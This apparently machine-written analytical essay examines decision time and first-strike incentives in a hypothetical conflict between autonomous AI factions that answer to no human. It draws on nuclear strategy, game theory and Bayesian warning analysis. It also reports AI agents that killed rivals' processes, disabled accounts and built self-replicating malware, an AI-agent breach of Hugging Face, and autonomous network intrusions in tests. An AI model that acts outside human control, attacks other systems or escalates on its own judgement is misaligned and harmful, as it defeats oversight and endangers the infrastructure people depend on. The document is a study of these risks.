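# Decision time in conflicts between fully autonomous AI factions

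## Autonomous AI factions and crisis stability

Decision time is the clock time a side in a conflict has to choose a response, from when it detects a possible attack until a response would come too late. Strategists have studied it mostly for nuclear-armed states, where people make the choice. The same problem arises for AI systems that control their own means of attack and can use them without human approval. Such systems could go from warning to attack much faster than any human chain of command, and researchers disagree about whether that makes an attack more likely.

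In a hypothetical case, two such groups of systems, A and B, each run their own data centres and can disable the other's, for example by breaking into the power and cooling controls. Both would rather keep running than fight. A then finds activity in its network that it cannot explain. The cause could be a software fault, a criminal, routine spying by B, or the start of an attack by B. If B is attacking, A may soon lose the machines it needs both to reason and to strike back. A can hold off or strike B first.

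A and B are AI factions, each made up of one or more AI systems that pursue shared goals, control their own resources and means of attack, and answer to no human. Their conflict involves no human ratification, meaning that no person has to approve an attack before it goes ahead. Software runs the whole decision loop, the repeated cycle of sensing, interpreting, choosing and acting.

Crisis stability and first-strike advantage are terms from the nuclear literature. Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. Glasser's *Nuclear pre-emption and crisis stability, 1985-1990* describes the opposite, crisis instability, as the existence of incentives to strike first in a crisis. First-strike advantage is how much better a side does by attacking first than by being attacked first.

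### Why AI factions might be rivals

The usual argument for why A and B would be at odds starts from how AI systems get their goals. Goldstein explains in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that systems learn their goals in training rather than having developers write them in directly. The training reward may not match what the designer wanted, and a goal that looked right in training may generalise badly to new situations. A system whose goals differ from the intended ones is misaligned. Two systems that became misaligned in separate training runs have no particular reason to be misaligned in the same way.

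Different goals can bring two AI factions into conflict because almost any goal is easier to reach with more power, autonomy and resources, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Faction A might want to prove theorems and faction B to run factories, but both would want the same chips and electricity. Goldstein makes this argument about AI and humanity. Applying it to two AI factions is an analogy, though no step in the argument depends on the opponent being human. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) considers two misaligned AGIs (artificial general intelligences, systems with broadly human capabilities) that race each other for resources or control. It suggests that the first to attack could force everyone else to react. Its discussion of this case is conjecture, because its theorems cover one AGI facing one human.

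### Strike or hold

Rivals need not fight. The table below gives the payoffs for A and B in arbitrary units, with A's payoff first in each cell.

| | B holds | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| **A strikes** | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

The numbers come from the economist Thomas Schelling's chapter on surprise attack in Schelling (1980). The chapter has the same title and addresses the same problem as *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a paper for the RAND Corporation. In Schelling's example, a householder and a burglar meet at night, both armed and both hoping that the burglar will just leave.

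If B holds, A gets 1 by holding and 0.5 by striking. Holding is each side's best reply to holding, so peace is stable because neither side gains by breaking it alone. If B strikes, A gets 0 by striking back at once and −0.5 by holding, so striking is the best reply to striking. Each side may therefore strike solely because it fears that the other will. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the same problem between humans and AI, where people fear that AI will gain the upper hand and AI anticipates a shutdown.

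How much fear does it take? Let *h* be the payoff from a successful surprise attack and −*h* the payoff from suffering one, and let *p* be the probability, in A's estimate, that B is about to strike. Then:

- holding is worth (1 − *p*) − *ph*;
- striking is worth (1 − *p*)*h*;
- striking is worth more whenever *p* > 1 − *h*.

With *h* at 0.5, as in the table, A strikes only if it thinks an attack is more likely than not. If *h* rises to 0.9, a probability of just over one in ten is enough, even though peace is still the best outcome for both sides and holding is still the best reply to holding.

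Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called this tipping point the "critical risk" and computed it a little differently. A side that strikes gets the full surprise-attack payoff even if the enemy was about to strike too, which lowers the tipping point for the table above from one half to one third. Ellsberg's main worry was vulnerable weapons, such as the American missiles planned for fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. The missiles would strengthen an American first strike, and so worsen the Soviet position if the Soviets waited, but a surprise attack could easily destroy them. Both sides' critical risks would therefore fall. A data centre from which an AI faction launches its attacks is similarly powerful if used first and of little use once disabled, though the analogy fits badly for a faction with many scattered copies of itself.

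### Whether fear compounds

Schelling found that mutual fear of attack does not build up step by step between calculating players. Suppose each side has a 20% chance of attacking by mistake or out of irrationality, and both know it. If both choose to hold, each has an expected payoff of 0.64, against 0.4 for a side that strikes while the other chooses to hold. Both therefore hold, and the chance of attack stays at 20% for each side. At 80% each, the expected payoff is 0.04 for holding and 0.1 for striking, so both attack for certain. In this model, the risk of accident either changes neither side's choice or makes both attack. A gradual spiral appeared only when Schelling replaced calculation with nervousness, so that each player's likelihood of shooting rose with the other's. *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (Powell 1989) goes further and describes games that are completely stable despite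 first-strike advantages.

These results are less reassuring than they look, because Schelling's players know each other's chances of error. Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, model two groups that each get a slightly different private reading of how much peace is worth. Each must then guess at the other's reading. The economists separate two motives:

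- the predatory motive, which is what a side gains by attacking a peaceful opponent;
- the preemptive motive, which is what it gains by attacking, rather than waiting, when the opponent attacks.

When everyone has the same information, whether peace is possible depends only on predation. Once the sides' readings differ, even by a tiny amount, preemption matters just as much. Between equal sides, peace then survives only if the loss from breaking it (1 − *h* in the notation above) exceeds the gain from not being caught waiting (*h*). Schelling's table, with *h* at 0.5, is exactly at this threshold. At 0.6, both sides fight in this model even though they still prefer peace to a successful surprise attack.

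In the same model, very destructive weapons usually deter attack because they ruin the attacker's prospects too, while weapons of middling power can make peace harder to keep. Unequal strength can also help keep the peace, because the stronger side has little to fear and the weaker side has little to gain from striking first, provided the weaker side keeps enough weapons to make attacking it unattractive. *The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020) uses a bargaining game and finds that one side's aggression encourages the other's when conflict does little harm to either side and the first mover has a large advantage, and discourages it otherwise. Peace between A and B therefore depends largely on whether disabling a data centre would cripple a faction or only set it back.

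### Why rational rivals fight at all

War destroys things the two sides could have divided, so there should nearly always be a settlement both prefer to fighting. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) concludes that rational leaders fail to reach one for essentially two reasons: they have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it, or they cannot credibly commit to keeping the settlement.

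One is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has a reason to bluff about them. Before the war of 1904, Japan's leaders knew that their army was better than Russia's leaders believed. Russia would have had no reason to believe them if they had simply said so, and explaining how they planned to win would have made winning less likely. A would be in much the same position if it knew of an unpatched flaw in B's control systems. If A proved that it could exploit the flaw, B would learn what to repair.

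The other answer is that neither side can commit to not attacking. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who both prefer leaving each other alone to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. A long future together does not help, because a dead gunslinger cannot retaliate in the next round. In the table, this is the case where *h* is above 1 and striking beats holding whatever the other side does.

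In Fearon's model, a larger first-strike advantage narrows the range of peaceful divisions that both sides would accept. Suppose A and B dispute a block of computing capacity, and fighting would cause each of them losses worth 0.3 of the block. If whoever strikes first wins with probability 0.6, each side needs at least 0.3 of the block to accept peace, and many divisions satisfy both. If the first striker wins with probability 0.9, each side needs at least 0.6, and no division can give both of them that much. In general, no peaceful division is self-enforcing if striking first rather than second raises a side's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined losses from war.

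Fearon doubted that real wars start in such a pure form. Even in July 1914, when European leaders put an extreme value on moving first, they did not reason that one side would attack regardless of what diplomacy achieved. First-strike advantage more plausibly makes other quarrels harder to settle. In the case shown in the table, each side would attack only if it expected the other to, and Fearon thought that communication should easily resolve this. Applying that conclusion to A and B is a strong claim, because it assumes that they have time to talk and some reason to believe each other.

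Clifton applies Fearon's causes of war to AGIs in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, part of Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni's series *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (2022). The essay begins with grounds for optimism, describing options that AGIs might have and states do not. An AGI might let a rival inspect a copy of it, or let copies of both sides examine each other and report back only what a bargain requires. Two AGIs might also jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty.

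Clifton gives three reasons why AGIs might still fight. They may be able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect a rival or build a successor. A very complex system's behaviour may be impossible to compress into a form a rival could check. Becoming transparent may be slow, so that a faction which stops to do it falls dangerously behind. Clifton also lists miscoordination as a cause of conflict. Each side may bind itself to demands that turn out to be incompatible with the other's, and better means of commitment do not solve this. Partial progress could even do harm, since an actor whose threats have become more credible may make more of them. These arguments are theoretical and treat AGIs as expected-utility maximisers, which real systems may only roughly resemble.

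### Two hypotheses about speed

Speed could push A either way. On the hasty-attack hypothesis, machine-speed weapons leave so little time between warning and damage that a faction must strike before it can find out what is happening. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a version of this argument about nuclear powers, in which autonomous weapons could disable a state's command systems, and perhaps its nuclear weapons, so quickly that it could no longer count on striking back. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, likewise warn of rapid unintended escalation if militaries hand command decisions to AI systems that are unreliable or prone to conflict.

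On the room-to-check hypothesis, a faction that thinks faster can do more with the same few seconds. A could test a dozen explanations for the odd activity, query B and perhaps verify the reply before a human officer finished reading the alert. Hammond and colleagues also suggest, in a footnote, that suitably robust AI systems could avoid some of the misjudgements that worsen human conflicts, because they can take in a lot of information quickly, consider many outcomes and give calibrated estimates of their own uncertainty. The two hypotheses differ on whether machine speed helps the attack or the checking more.

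No conflict between AI factions is on record, and the nearest observed case is small. In an Anthropic experiment described in Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026), several AI agents shared one computer system and had orders to rewrite the same program in different languages. None of them knew at first that the others existed. Within four hours of noticing one another, they had concluded that their rivals were interfering on purpose and had begun fighting. According to TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war*, they killed each other's processes and disabled rival accounts, and Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Agents Wage Malware 'Turf War'*, reports that they escalated to self-replicating malware. A might make a very similar misreading. But these agents were doing jobs that people had given them in a controlled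 test, and neither their survival nor territory was at stake. By contrast, i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) describes cases, documented by the research organisation METR, in which other agents gave up their own chance of completing a task to benefit the group.

The rest of the evidence is indirect. The history of nuclear early warning includes real cases of ambiguous alarms under time pressure, but people made the decisions. In automated markets, programs react to one another faster than anyone can follow, though the risk is financial and no weapons are involved. Researchers can watch AI models choose whether to escalate in simulated crises, but the stakes are invented. Game theory can show what would follow from given payoffs, but nobody has measured the payoffs for A and B.

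## How much time a faction has to decide

The hasty-attack and room-to-check hypotheses differ on how much A could work out before it had to act. That depends on how fast A thinks, what kind of attack it fears, how soon it would notice the attack and how long it would need to carry out a response.

### Decision time and thinking budget

A defender cannot spend the whole length of an attack deliberating. Its sensors take time to register the attack, warnings and orders take time to travel, and the response itself takes time, whether that means launching a missile or cutting a network connection. Decision time is what remains:

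*decision time = time until the attack takes effect − detection time − communication time − response time*

A ballistic missile takes roughly 30 minutes to fly from one continent to another. Suppose the defender needs 3 minutes to detect the launch, 2 to pass messages and 10 to launch a reply. That leaves 15 minutes to decide.

The amount of reasoning that fits into those minutes is the thinking budget:

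*thinking budget = decision time × thinking speed*

If a missile attack leaves 15 minutes to decide, a system that thinks 1,000 times faster than a person can do the equivalent of about 10 days of human thinking. If a network attack leaves one second, the system can do the equivalent of about 17 minutes, slightly more than a human leader facing the missile would have.

The figure of 1,000 is an assumption. For comparison, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, timed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a reverse-engineering task (working out how a piece of software operates by taking it apart). According to Digital Today, the model took 10 minutes 22 seconds, about 70 times faster than a human expert, who could spend about 12 hours. At that speed, a faction would have the equivalent of 17.5 hours to respond to the missile and 70 seconds to respond to the network attack.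 One task is weak evidence of general thinking speed, and speed helps only on problems that a system can solve. GPT-5.5's average success rate on the hardest tasks in that evaluation was 71.4%.

Running one copy of a system faster speeds up all of its reasoning, while running more copies only speeds up work that can be divided among them. Faction A could have a thousand copies each check a different explanation at the same time, but extra copies would not shorten an argument in which each step depends on the one before.

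Faster attacks reduce how much a defender can think through only if attacks speed up more than thinking does. Suppose a human defender had an hour to respond to a network attack, and an AI faction that thinks 1,000 times faster has one second. The attack is 3,600 times faster, so the AI faction can do only as much thinking as a human could in about 17 minutes. If the human defender had had only 10 minutes, the AI faction could do more thinking than the human did.

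Faster thinking does not help, however, when a faction has no time to decide. Suppose an attack takes 60 seconds to do its damage, and detection, communication and response together take 51. The defender has 9 seconds to decide. At 1,000 times human speed, it can do two and a half hours of human thinking in that time. If the attack takes half as long and the delays stay the same, no decision time is left, even for a system a million times faster than a person. The system could only absorb the attack, respond by a rule it had fixed beforehand, or strike before there was any warning. The hasty-attack hypothesis is strongest in this case, because slow sensors and slow responses leave no time to think.

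A faction has assured retaliation if it can strike back effectively even after absorbing a first strike. Such a faction can wait until after an attack lands to decide whether to retaliate. Impact is its deadline only for responses that must come before the damage, such as blocking the attack or moving its work to other machines.

### The speed of evidence

Faster thinking lets A do more with the data it has, but sensors and signals still limit how quickly it gets new data. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so a message to B, 10,000 km away, and an instant reply would take about 0.1 seconds in total. A could therefore complete about ten exchanges with B in one second. If A thought 1,000 times faster than a person, each reply would take the equivalent of 100 seconds to arrive. Doubling A's thinking speed would raise its thinking time in that second from the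 equivalent of 17 minutes to 33, but it would still receive only about ten replies.

Fifteen minutes would allow about 9,000 exchanges over the same link, so in the missile case the sensors are more likely than the link to slow the decision. A satellite can detect the heat of a rocket's engines soon after launch, but an ordinary ground radar cannot detect the missile until it rises above the horizon. An AI faction would have to wait for the radar as long as a human crew would, and might spend most of its ten days of thought rechecking the satellite data.

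Weapons have physical limits as well. Better software cannot make a long-range ballistic missile's flight much shorter, because the missile already travels at about 7 km per second and would go into orbit at about 8. A signal crosses 10,000 km of fibre in 0.05 seconds, about 36,000 times faster than the missile covers a similar distance. How long a network attack takes to work depends much more on the attacker's preparation and the target than on the signal's travel time. A data centre stops at once if it loses power and has no working batteries, but if it loses cooling it heats up over minutes, which may be long enough to save some of its work.

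### Shared speed and a lead for one side

Suppose a network attack consists entirely of reasoning that would take a person an hour, and there are no other delays. The table shows how much clock time the defender would have and how much human thinking time that would be equivalent to.

| Thinking speed (person = 1) | B attacks A | A attacks B |
|---|---|---|
| A 1, B 1 | 1 hour, worth 1 hour | 1 hour, worth 1 hour |
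| A 1,000, B 1,000 | 3.6 seconds, worth 1 hour | 3.6 seconds, worth 1 hour |
| A 1,000, B 100 | 36 seconds, worth 10 hours | 3.6 seconds, worth 6 minutes |

If factions A and B speed up equally, an attack takes far less clock time, but the defender can do just as much thinking as before. If A is ten times faster than B, A can do a hundred times as much thinking as B when under attack, because A has ten times as long to respond and thinks ten times as fast.

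When both factions speed up equally, they keep the same effective decision time only if every other delay shrinks in proportion. Suppose that isolating a data centre from the network takes a fixed 2 seconds, and that an attack would take an hour at human speed. If both sides run at 1,000 times human speed, the attack takes 3.6 seconds. That leaves the defender 1.6 seconds to think, equivalent to about 27 minutes at human speed instead of the full hour. At 2,000 times human speed, the attack takes 1.8 seconds, which leaves no time to think. Both sides can therefore lose their decision time even if neither becomes faster than the other.

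A lead in thinking speed matters less against missiles, because thinking faster does not make the attacker's missile arrive sooner. With 15 minutes to choose, A would have the equivalent of 10 days of human thinking, and B, at 100 times human speed, would have about 25 hours. Either is probably enough to work through the readings of a few sensors.

In a network conflict, a lead in thinking speed would let faction A gain more from a surprise attack on faction B and leave A with less to fear from one. Such inequality can help keep the peace in Chassang and Padro i Miquel's model. But if A's lead is growing and B expects to be helpless next month, B has a reason to attack this month, and A cannot credibly promise not to use its future advantage. This is a version of the commitment problem that Fearon described. Both points come from theory about human groups and states, and applying them to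 differences in thinking speed is an analogy.

### Measured speeds of attack and defence

The available measurements cover AI models breaking into simulated networks and intruders breaking into real ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on the institute's hardest simulated company network, which had no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in without human help in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in.

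Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the attacks took GPT-6.2 Astra a median of 15.4 hours and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, 42.6 hours. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes. A defender that noticed such an attack at the start would have most of a day to respond, which for a fast-thinking defender would be equivalent to months or years.

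These times could mislead in either direction. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching or responding, so the test did not show whether the models could avoid detection. A setup error also gave them more access to internal systems at the start than the institute intended. But the institute regards the result as a minimum for what the models can do. The institute had the models' cyber safeguards switched off, which makes the test less like public use but more like an AI faction, since nobody could impose such safeguards on it.

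AI models could become able to complete longer tasks without working any faster. The AI Security Institute's Frontier AI Trends Report gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for the length of software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. A 32-step network attack that the institute also uses is a better basis for comparing speed. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) reports that a skilled human hacker would usually need 20 hours for the attack, and that AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI finished it much more quickly.

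Reliability also affects whether a fast attack is worth launching. In the tests covered by the trends report, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed one simulated attack on a small, undefended network in 6 of 10 attempts and another in 3 of 10. A faction with those odds would risk alerting its rival without disabling it. The two Astra models succeeded in every attempt on a harder network, which removes much of that risk, at least where nobody is defending.

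#### Preparation before the attack

On real networks, single steps of an attack can be much quicker. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) tracks breakout time, which it defines as the time between an intruder's first access and their move to another system. Criminal groups averaged 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. In one intrusion, the thieves began copying data out within four minutes of getting in.

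An even larger change came from preparation. Some criminals specialise in breaking into a network and then handing it over to a second group, which may, for example, install ransomware. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time between first access and hand-off fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The hand-off became more than 1,300 times faster without anyone having to think faster, because the first group increasingly installs the second group's preferred tools during the original break-in.

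CrowdStrike says AI has accelerated attacks, but Kutscher, who works for the incident-response firm Mandiant, does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. The attackers in these figures are not AI factions, so the figures show only how quickly the steps of an attack can happen on real networks.

Faction B could do the same to A. It might spend 15 hours in peacetime quietly getting into A's power controls and then need only a second to use them. A would have hours or even months to respond if it found the intruder during the preparation, but a second or less if it noticed nothing until B cut the power.

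Detection is therefore probably the most important delay in the formula for network attacks, and it is currently slow. In the investigations that Kutscher reports, intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, the median was 122 days. An AI faction might watch its own machines far more closely than most companies do, but its rival might also hide far better than most criminals.

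#### An AI-run attack on a real company

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) calls this apparently one of the first documented cyberattacks driven by an AI agent. According to the company's technical timeline, quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the agents were inside its infrastructure for roughly two and a half days. The company recovered records of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds. Individual actions may have been much faster, but the intrusion took days. breached.company (2026), a less reliable source, reports that later investigations corrected early accounts of a single agent acting over a weekend.

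AI also sped up the defence. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), language models sorting through security data helped to flag the intrusion, and AI agents then analysed the attackers' actions in hours, a job that would usually take days. The company lost some time because commercial AI models refused to process the attack data, so it had to switch to a model on its own machines. An AI faction that ran its own models would not have that problem. After the attack, the company changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes, but a delay of minutes would take up the whole decision time in a conflict between AI factions.

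The agents turned out to be OpenAI's, and the attack was accidental. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. If Hugging Face had asked OpenAI during the intrusion whether it was attacking, OpenAI could have honestly said no. An AI faction that loses track of its own agents could give its rival the same wrong answer in a tenth of a second.

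### Weapon speed and decision speed

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, describe machine speed as both a source of pressure and a way to buy time. The pressure comes partly from what they call tight coupling, in which one action directly causes another and a person has little time or opportunity to step in. They warn that the need to fight at machine speed could increase the risk of unintended escalation. (A later section covers how automated systems provoke each other.) They also expect the states that most fear losing their ability to retaliate to accept the most risk from automation. A state confident that its weapons would survive has less use for the extra speed.

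Automation can give a faction more time to decide if it shortens the steps around the decision but not the decision itself. According to Horowitz and colleagues, Russia could reportedly retarget and launch all its missiles within 10 seconds of an order. In the missile example above, cutting the response time from 10 minutes to 10 seconds would increase the decision time from 15 minutes to nearly 25. But a launch with fewer steps also has fewer safeguards, so an accident or an unauthorised order is more likely to end in catastrophe.

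Automation can also move the deadline for a decision. The Soviet Union designed its Perimeter system to make retaliation possible even after a strike had killed the leadership. According to former Soviet officers, the system was also partly meant to calm those leaders. If they could count on retaliation, they would feel less pressure to launch their weapons on an ambiguous warning for fear of losing them.

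Horowitz and colleagues wrote mainly about older, rule-based automation in forces where people still decide. One of their main worries is automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine over their own judgement. That worry does not apply directly to a faction without people, although one AI system might rely too readily on another's warning. Tight coupling would remain a problem, and could be worse, because decisions would not be slowed by waiting for human approval.

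A counterargument is that the pace of a nuclear conflict usually depends on the weapons, however fast each side decides. While the missile is in the air, a defender that decides in one second gains little over one that decides in ten minutes, unless the time saved would protect more of its forces or make its retaliation more effective. If the enemy's strike is limited, the defender has reason to delay escalation and protect its forces. If the strike is meant to disarm the defender, the enemy is already too committed for a quick reply to make it stop, and the defender's main remaining option is to retaliate. A hasty reply also increases the risk of acting on a false alarm, so it is often better to wait for data from more sensors.

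This argument is convincing for weapons that can survive an attack, such as missiles on hidden submarines. It is weaker for the exposed missiles that worried Ellsberg, because a side that waits may lose them. Even then, the pressure to decide quickly comes from the flight time of the incoming missiles and the vulnerability of the missile sites, and faster thinking gives the defender more chances to examine the warning before the same deadline.

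Decision speed determines how fast a conflict moves mainly when weapons take effect almost at once. Examples are laser weapons, short-range combat, network attacks, and a conflict in which A and B try to shut down each other's data centres. Network attacks fit only partly, because the measurements above show that breaking in can still take many hours and only the last step is nearly instantaneous. A faction that finds intruders early may therefore never have to make a decision in one second.

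Fast conflicts could also make slower ones more dangerous. A network attack might spread, perhaps by accident, into the systems that warn of missiles or control them, and the faction that owns those systems might think a first strike is being prepared. In the missile example, an attack on the warning satellites that delayed detection from 3 minutes to 18 would leave no time to decide.

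## When to act on an ambiguous signal

If A still has some decision time left, how sure it should be that B is attacking before A strikes depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do.

### The strike threshold

Let *G* be what A saves by striking first instead of holding if B really is attacking, and let *L* be what A loses by striking first if B is not. If *p* is the probability that the attack is real, a strike saves *pG* on average and costs (1 − *p*)*L*. Striking is better than holding when

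*p > L / (L + G)*

The right-hand side is the strike threshold. If, for illustration, *L* is 80 and *G* is 20, the threshold is 0.8, so A should hold unless it is more than 80% sure. This threshold is the same kind of tipping point as Ellsberg's critical risk.

Only the ratio of *L* to *G* matters, so a conflict with stakes a million times larger can have the same threshold. *G* shrinks if A's machines can survive B's attack. It also shrinks if B's weapons can survive A's attack, because A's strike then prevents little of the damage. When *G* reaches zero, the threshold is 1, and A should not strike even if A is certain that B is attacking. Ellsberg favoured submarines and mobile missiles for the United States partly for this reason. If a Soviet strike could not destroy them, Soviet leaders would prefer to wait even if they were sure of an American attack. But if American weapons were very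 vulnerable, Soviet leaders could rationally strike even on the ambiguous signs that every warning system occasionally produces.

### Weighing the readings

Suppose each of A's sensors gives a positive reading in 80% of real attacks and in 20% of false alarms, and the sensors err independently. By Bayes' rule, each positive reading multiplies the odds of an attack (the probability that it is real divided by the probability that it is not) by 80/20, or 4, and each negative reading divides them by 4. The final odds also depend on the prior, the probability A assigned to an attack before checking any sensor.

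| Positive readings in a row | Probability of attack, prior 1% | Probability of attack, prior 20% | How often a false alarm produces them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 50% | 20% |
| 2 | 14% | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 39% | 94% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 72% | 98% | 0.16% |
| 5 | 91% | 99.6% | 0.03% |

In calm times, with a prior of 1%, A needs five positive readings to pass the 80% threshold. In a crisis, with a prior of 20%, two readings bring A exactly to the threshold, where striking and holding are worth the same, and any further suspicion would lead it to strike.

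Out of 1,000 alarms in such a crisis, 200 are real and 800 are false. Two positive readings appear in 128 of the real attacks and in 32, or 4%, of the false alarms. If a faction strikes whenever it gets two positive readings, one strike in five therefore hits a rival that was not attacking. The risk also accumulates, and after 17 false alarms the faction is slightly more likely than not to have started at least one war by mistake.

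If the deadline leaves time for only three readings and the prior is 1%, three positive readings raise A's estimate to about 39%. A strike would then be worse than holding by about 41 units on average, so A should hold. If the deadline in the crisis case left time for only one reading, A's estimate would be 50%, and it should hold there too. With these stakes, lost time alone therefore favours holding, because it leaves A less sure.

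Given the same signal, an attack is much more likely if its prior probability was high. The odds at 20% are about 25 times the odds at 1%, a bigger difference than two positive readings would make. States may also require less evidence in a crisis. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) assumes that the United States and Russia require warnings from two families of sensors in calm times but from only one in a crisis. Requiring less evidence is consistent with Bayes' rule if the crisis has made an attack more likely, but it also lets more false alarms through.

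A first strike that would disarm its victim also favours attack, because it raises *G*. If *G* rises from 20 to 320 and *L* stays at 80, the threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.2. Three positive readings are then enough to reach it even with a prior of 1%, and a faction in a crisis is already at the threshold before any sensor reports.

A can also wrongly decide to attack if it treats uncertainty as evidence of a threat. Suppose two sensors fail to report before the deadline, and sensors fail equally often whether or not B is attacking. The missing readings are then not evidence either way, so A's estimate of the probability that B is attacking should stay at 20%. If A counts each missing reading as positive to be safe, its estimate rises to 80% without any new evidence.

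More thinking can help if it makes each reading more informative. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes AI tools that could do this for nuclear warning, for example by comparing the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles or by spotting a faulty sensor. If better analysis cut A's false positives from 20% to 5%, each positive reading would multiply the odds by 16 instead of 4. Three positive readings would then raise A's estimate from 1% to about 98%, and a false alarm would produce all three only once in 8,000 times. But Agahi points out that detecting a launch does not settle whether it is a genuine threat. Hugging Face could have been certain that OpenAI's agents were in its systems and still have been wrong to conclude that OpenAI was attacking it.

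### Waiting for another reading

The strike threshold compares striking now with not striking at all, but A can usually also wait for another reading. The standard method for such problems is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald proposed in 1945. As the Psychonomic Society's *Shrinking boundaries during sequences of sequential sampling* explains, the test adds up the logarithms of the likelihood ratios, which measure how strongly each piece of evidence favours one explanation over the other. The observer stops when the total reaches an upper or lower limit.

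With logarithms to base 4, each positive reading adds 1 to A's total and each negative reading subtracts 1. A faction with a prior of 20% starts at −1 and reaches the strike threshold at +1. One with a prior of 1% starts at about −3.3.

While A can still wait, it should require more than 80% before striking. Suppose it has reached 80% and can take one more reading without loss. Striking if the reading is positive and holding if it is negative is worth 9.6 units more on average than striking or holding immediately. Such a reading is useful until A reaches 94%, above which even a negative result would leave it over the 80% threshold. *Opportunistic Detection Rules* (2016) finds the same structure in a related problem, where the best rule uses one threshold while more samples can still arrive and another at the last sample, when the observer must decide. A's 80% threshold corresponds to the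 one used at the last sample.

#### The risk of being hit while waiting

Waiting is dangerous if B's attack may land before the next reading arrives. Let *q* be the chance of that happening if the attack is real, and suppose that A then loses everything a first strike would have saved. Compared with holding throughout:

- striking now is worth 20*p* − 80(1 − *p*);
- waiting for one more reading, and striking only if it is positive, is worth 16*p*(1 − *q*) − 16(1 − *p*).

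The table shows how large *q* has to be before A does better by striking at once.

| A's current probability of attack | Strike now only if *q* is above |
|---|---|
| 80% | 75% |
| 85% | 46% |
| 90% | 19% |
| 94% | about 0 |

A faction that is 85% sure should therefore still wait, unless a real attack would have nearly an even chance of landing first. This conclusion assumes that a mistaken strike does four times as much harm as a justified one prevents. If the stakes are reversed, so that *L* is 20 and *G* is 80, even a risk-free reading has no value once A is 50% sure.

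Waiting can also produce evidence without any new sensor reading. If a real attack had a 50% chance of landing within the last second and nothing landed, the odds of an attack fall by half. A faction that had put the probability of an attack at 80% would lower it to 67%. Many mathematical models of deadlines leave this out. *Balancing Suspense and Surprise* (2016) notes that earlier models drew the deadline from a known distribution that did not depend on which hypothesis was true. In A's case, the deadline exists only if the attack is real.

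#### What a deadline changes

In *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, Frazier and Yu work out the best rule for an observer who must choose between two hypotheses before a deadline that may come at a random time. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1, each step of delay adds a small penalty, and the penalty for missing the deadline is at least 0.5. With no deadline, the best rule is Wald's, in which the observer gathers evidence until it reaches one of two fixed limits, each favouring one hypothesis. With a deadline, the limits move towards each other and eventually meet, so near the end the observer should accept evidence that would have been too weak at the start.

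In that model the limits meet at 50% because the two kinds of error are equally bad. With A's stakes they would meet at 80%. Time pressure can therefore reduce the certainty A demands from 94% to 80%, but no further. Running out of time does not justify a faction's strike at 39%.

Uncertainty about the deadline has a similar effect. In Frazier and Yu's simulations, each observation was weak, with a positive result 55% of the time under one hypothesis and 45% under the other, and the deadline came after 40 steps on average. When the deadline was less predictable, the best rule stopped earlier and made more mistakes, because time could run out earlier. AI factions could face much of this uncertainty, since neither A nor B would have seen the other's weapons used.

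Two of the model's conditions matter for A. The first is that missing the deadline is seriously harmful. If it would do less harm than a likely mistake, Frazier and Yu note, the observer may prefer to let the deadline pass, and the range of evidence on which it keeps waiting may widen over time. A faction with assured retaliation is in roughly this position. The second condition is that the longer the deadline has not come, the more likely it is to come at any moment. A network attack might not meet this condition if it could cut the power at once or take hours to overheat the machines. Once the first few seconds had passed safely, A could expect to have more time left than it did at the start, and the proof that the limits narrow would not apply.

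*Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2015) models a person who gathers information about two options and loses something with each moment spent doing so. If the person follows the best rule for when to stop, quick choices are more often correct than slow ones, because clear evidence ends the search early. This result holds only if the person's prior beliefs are correct, so a faction that wrongly expects an attack could decide quickly and still be wrong.

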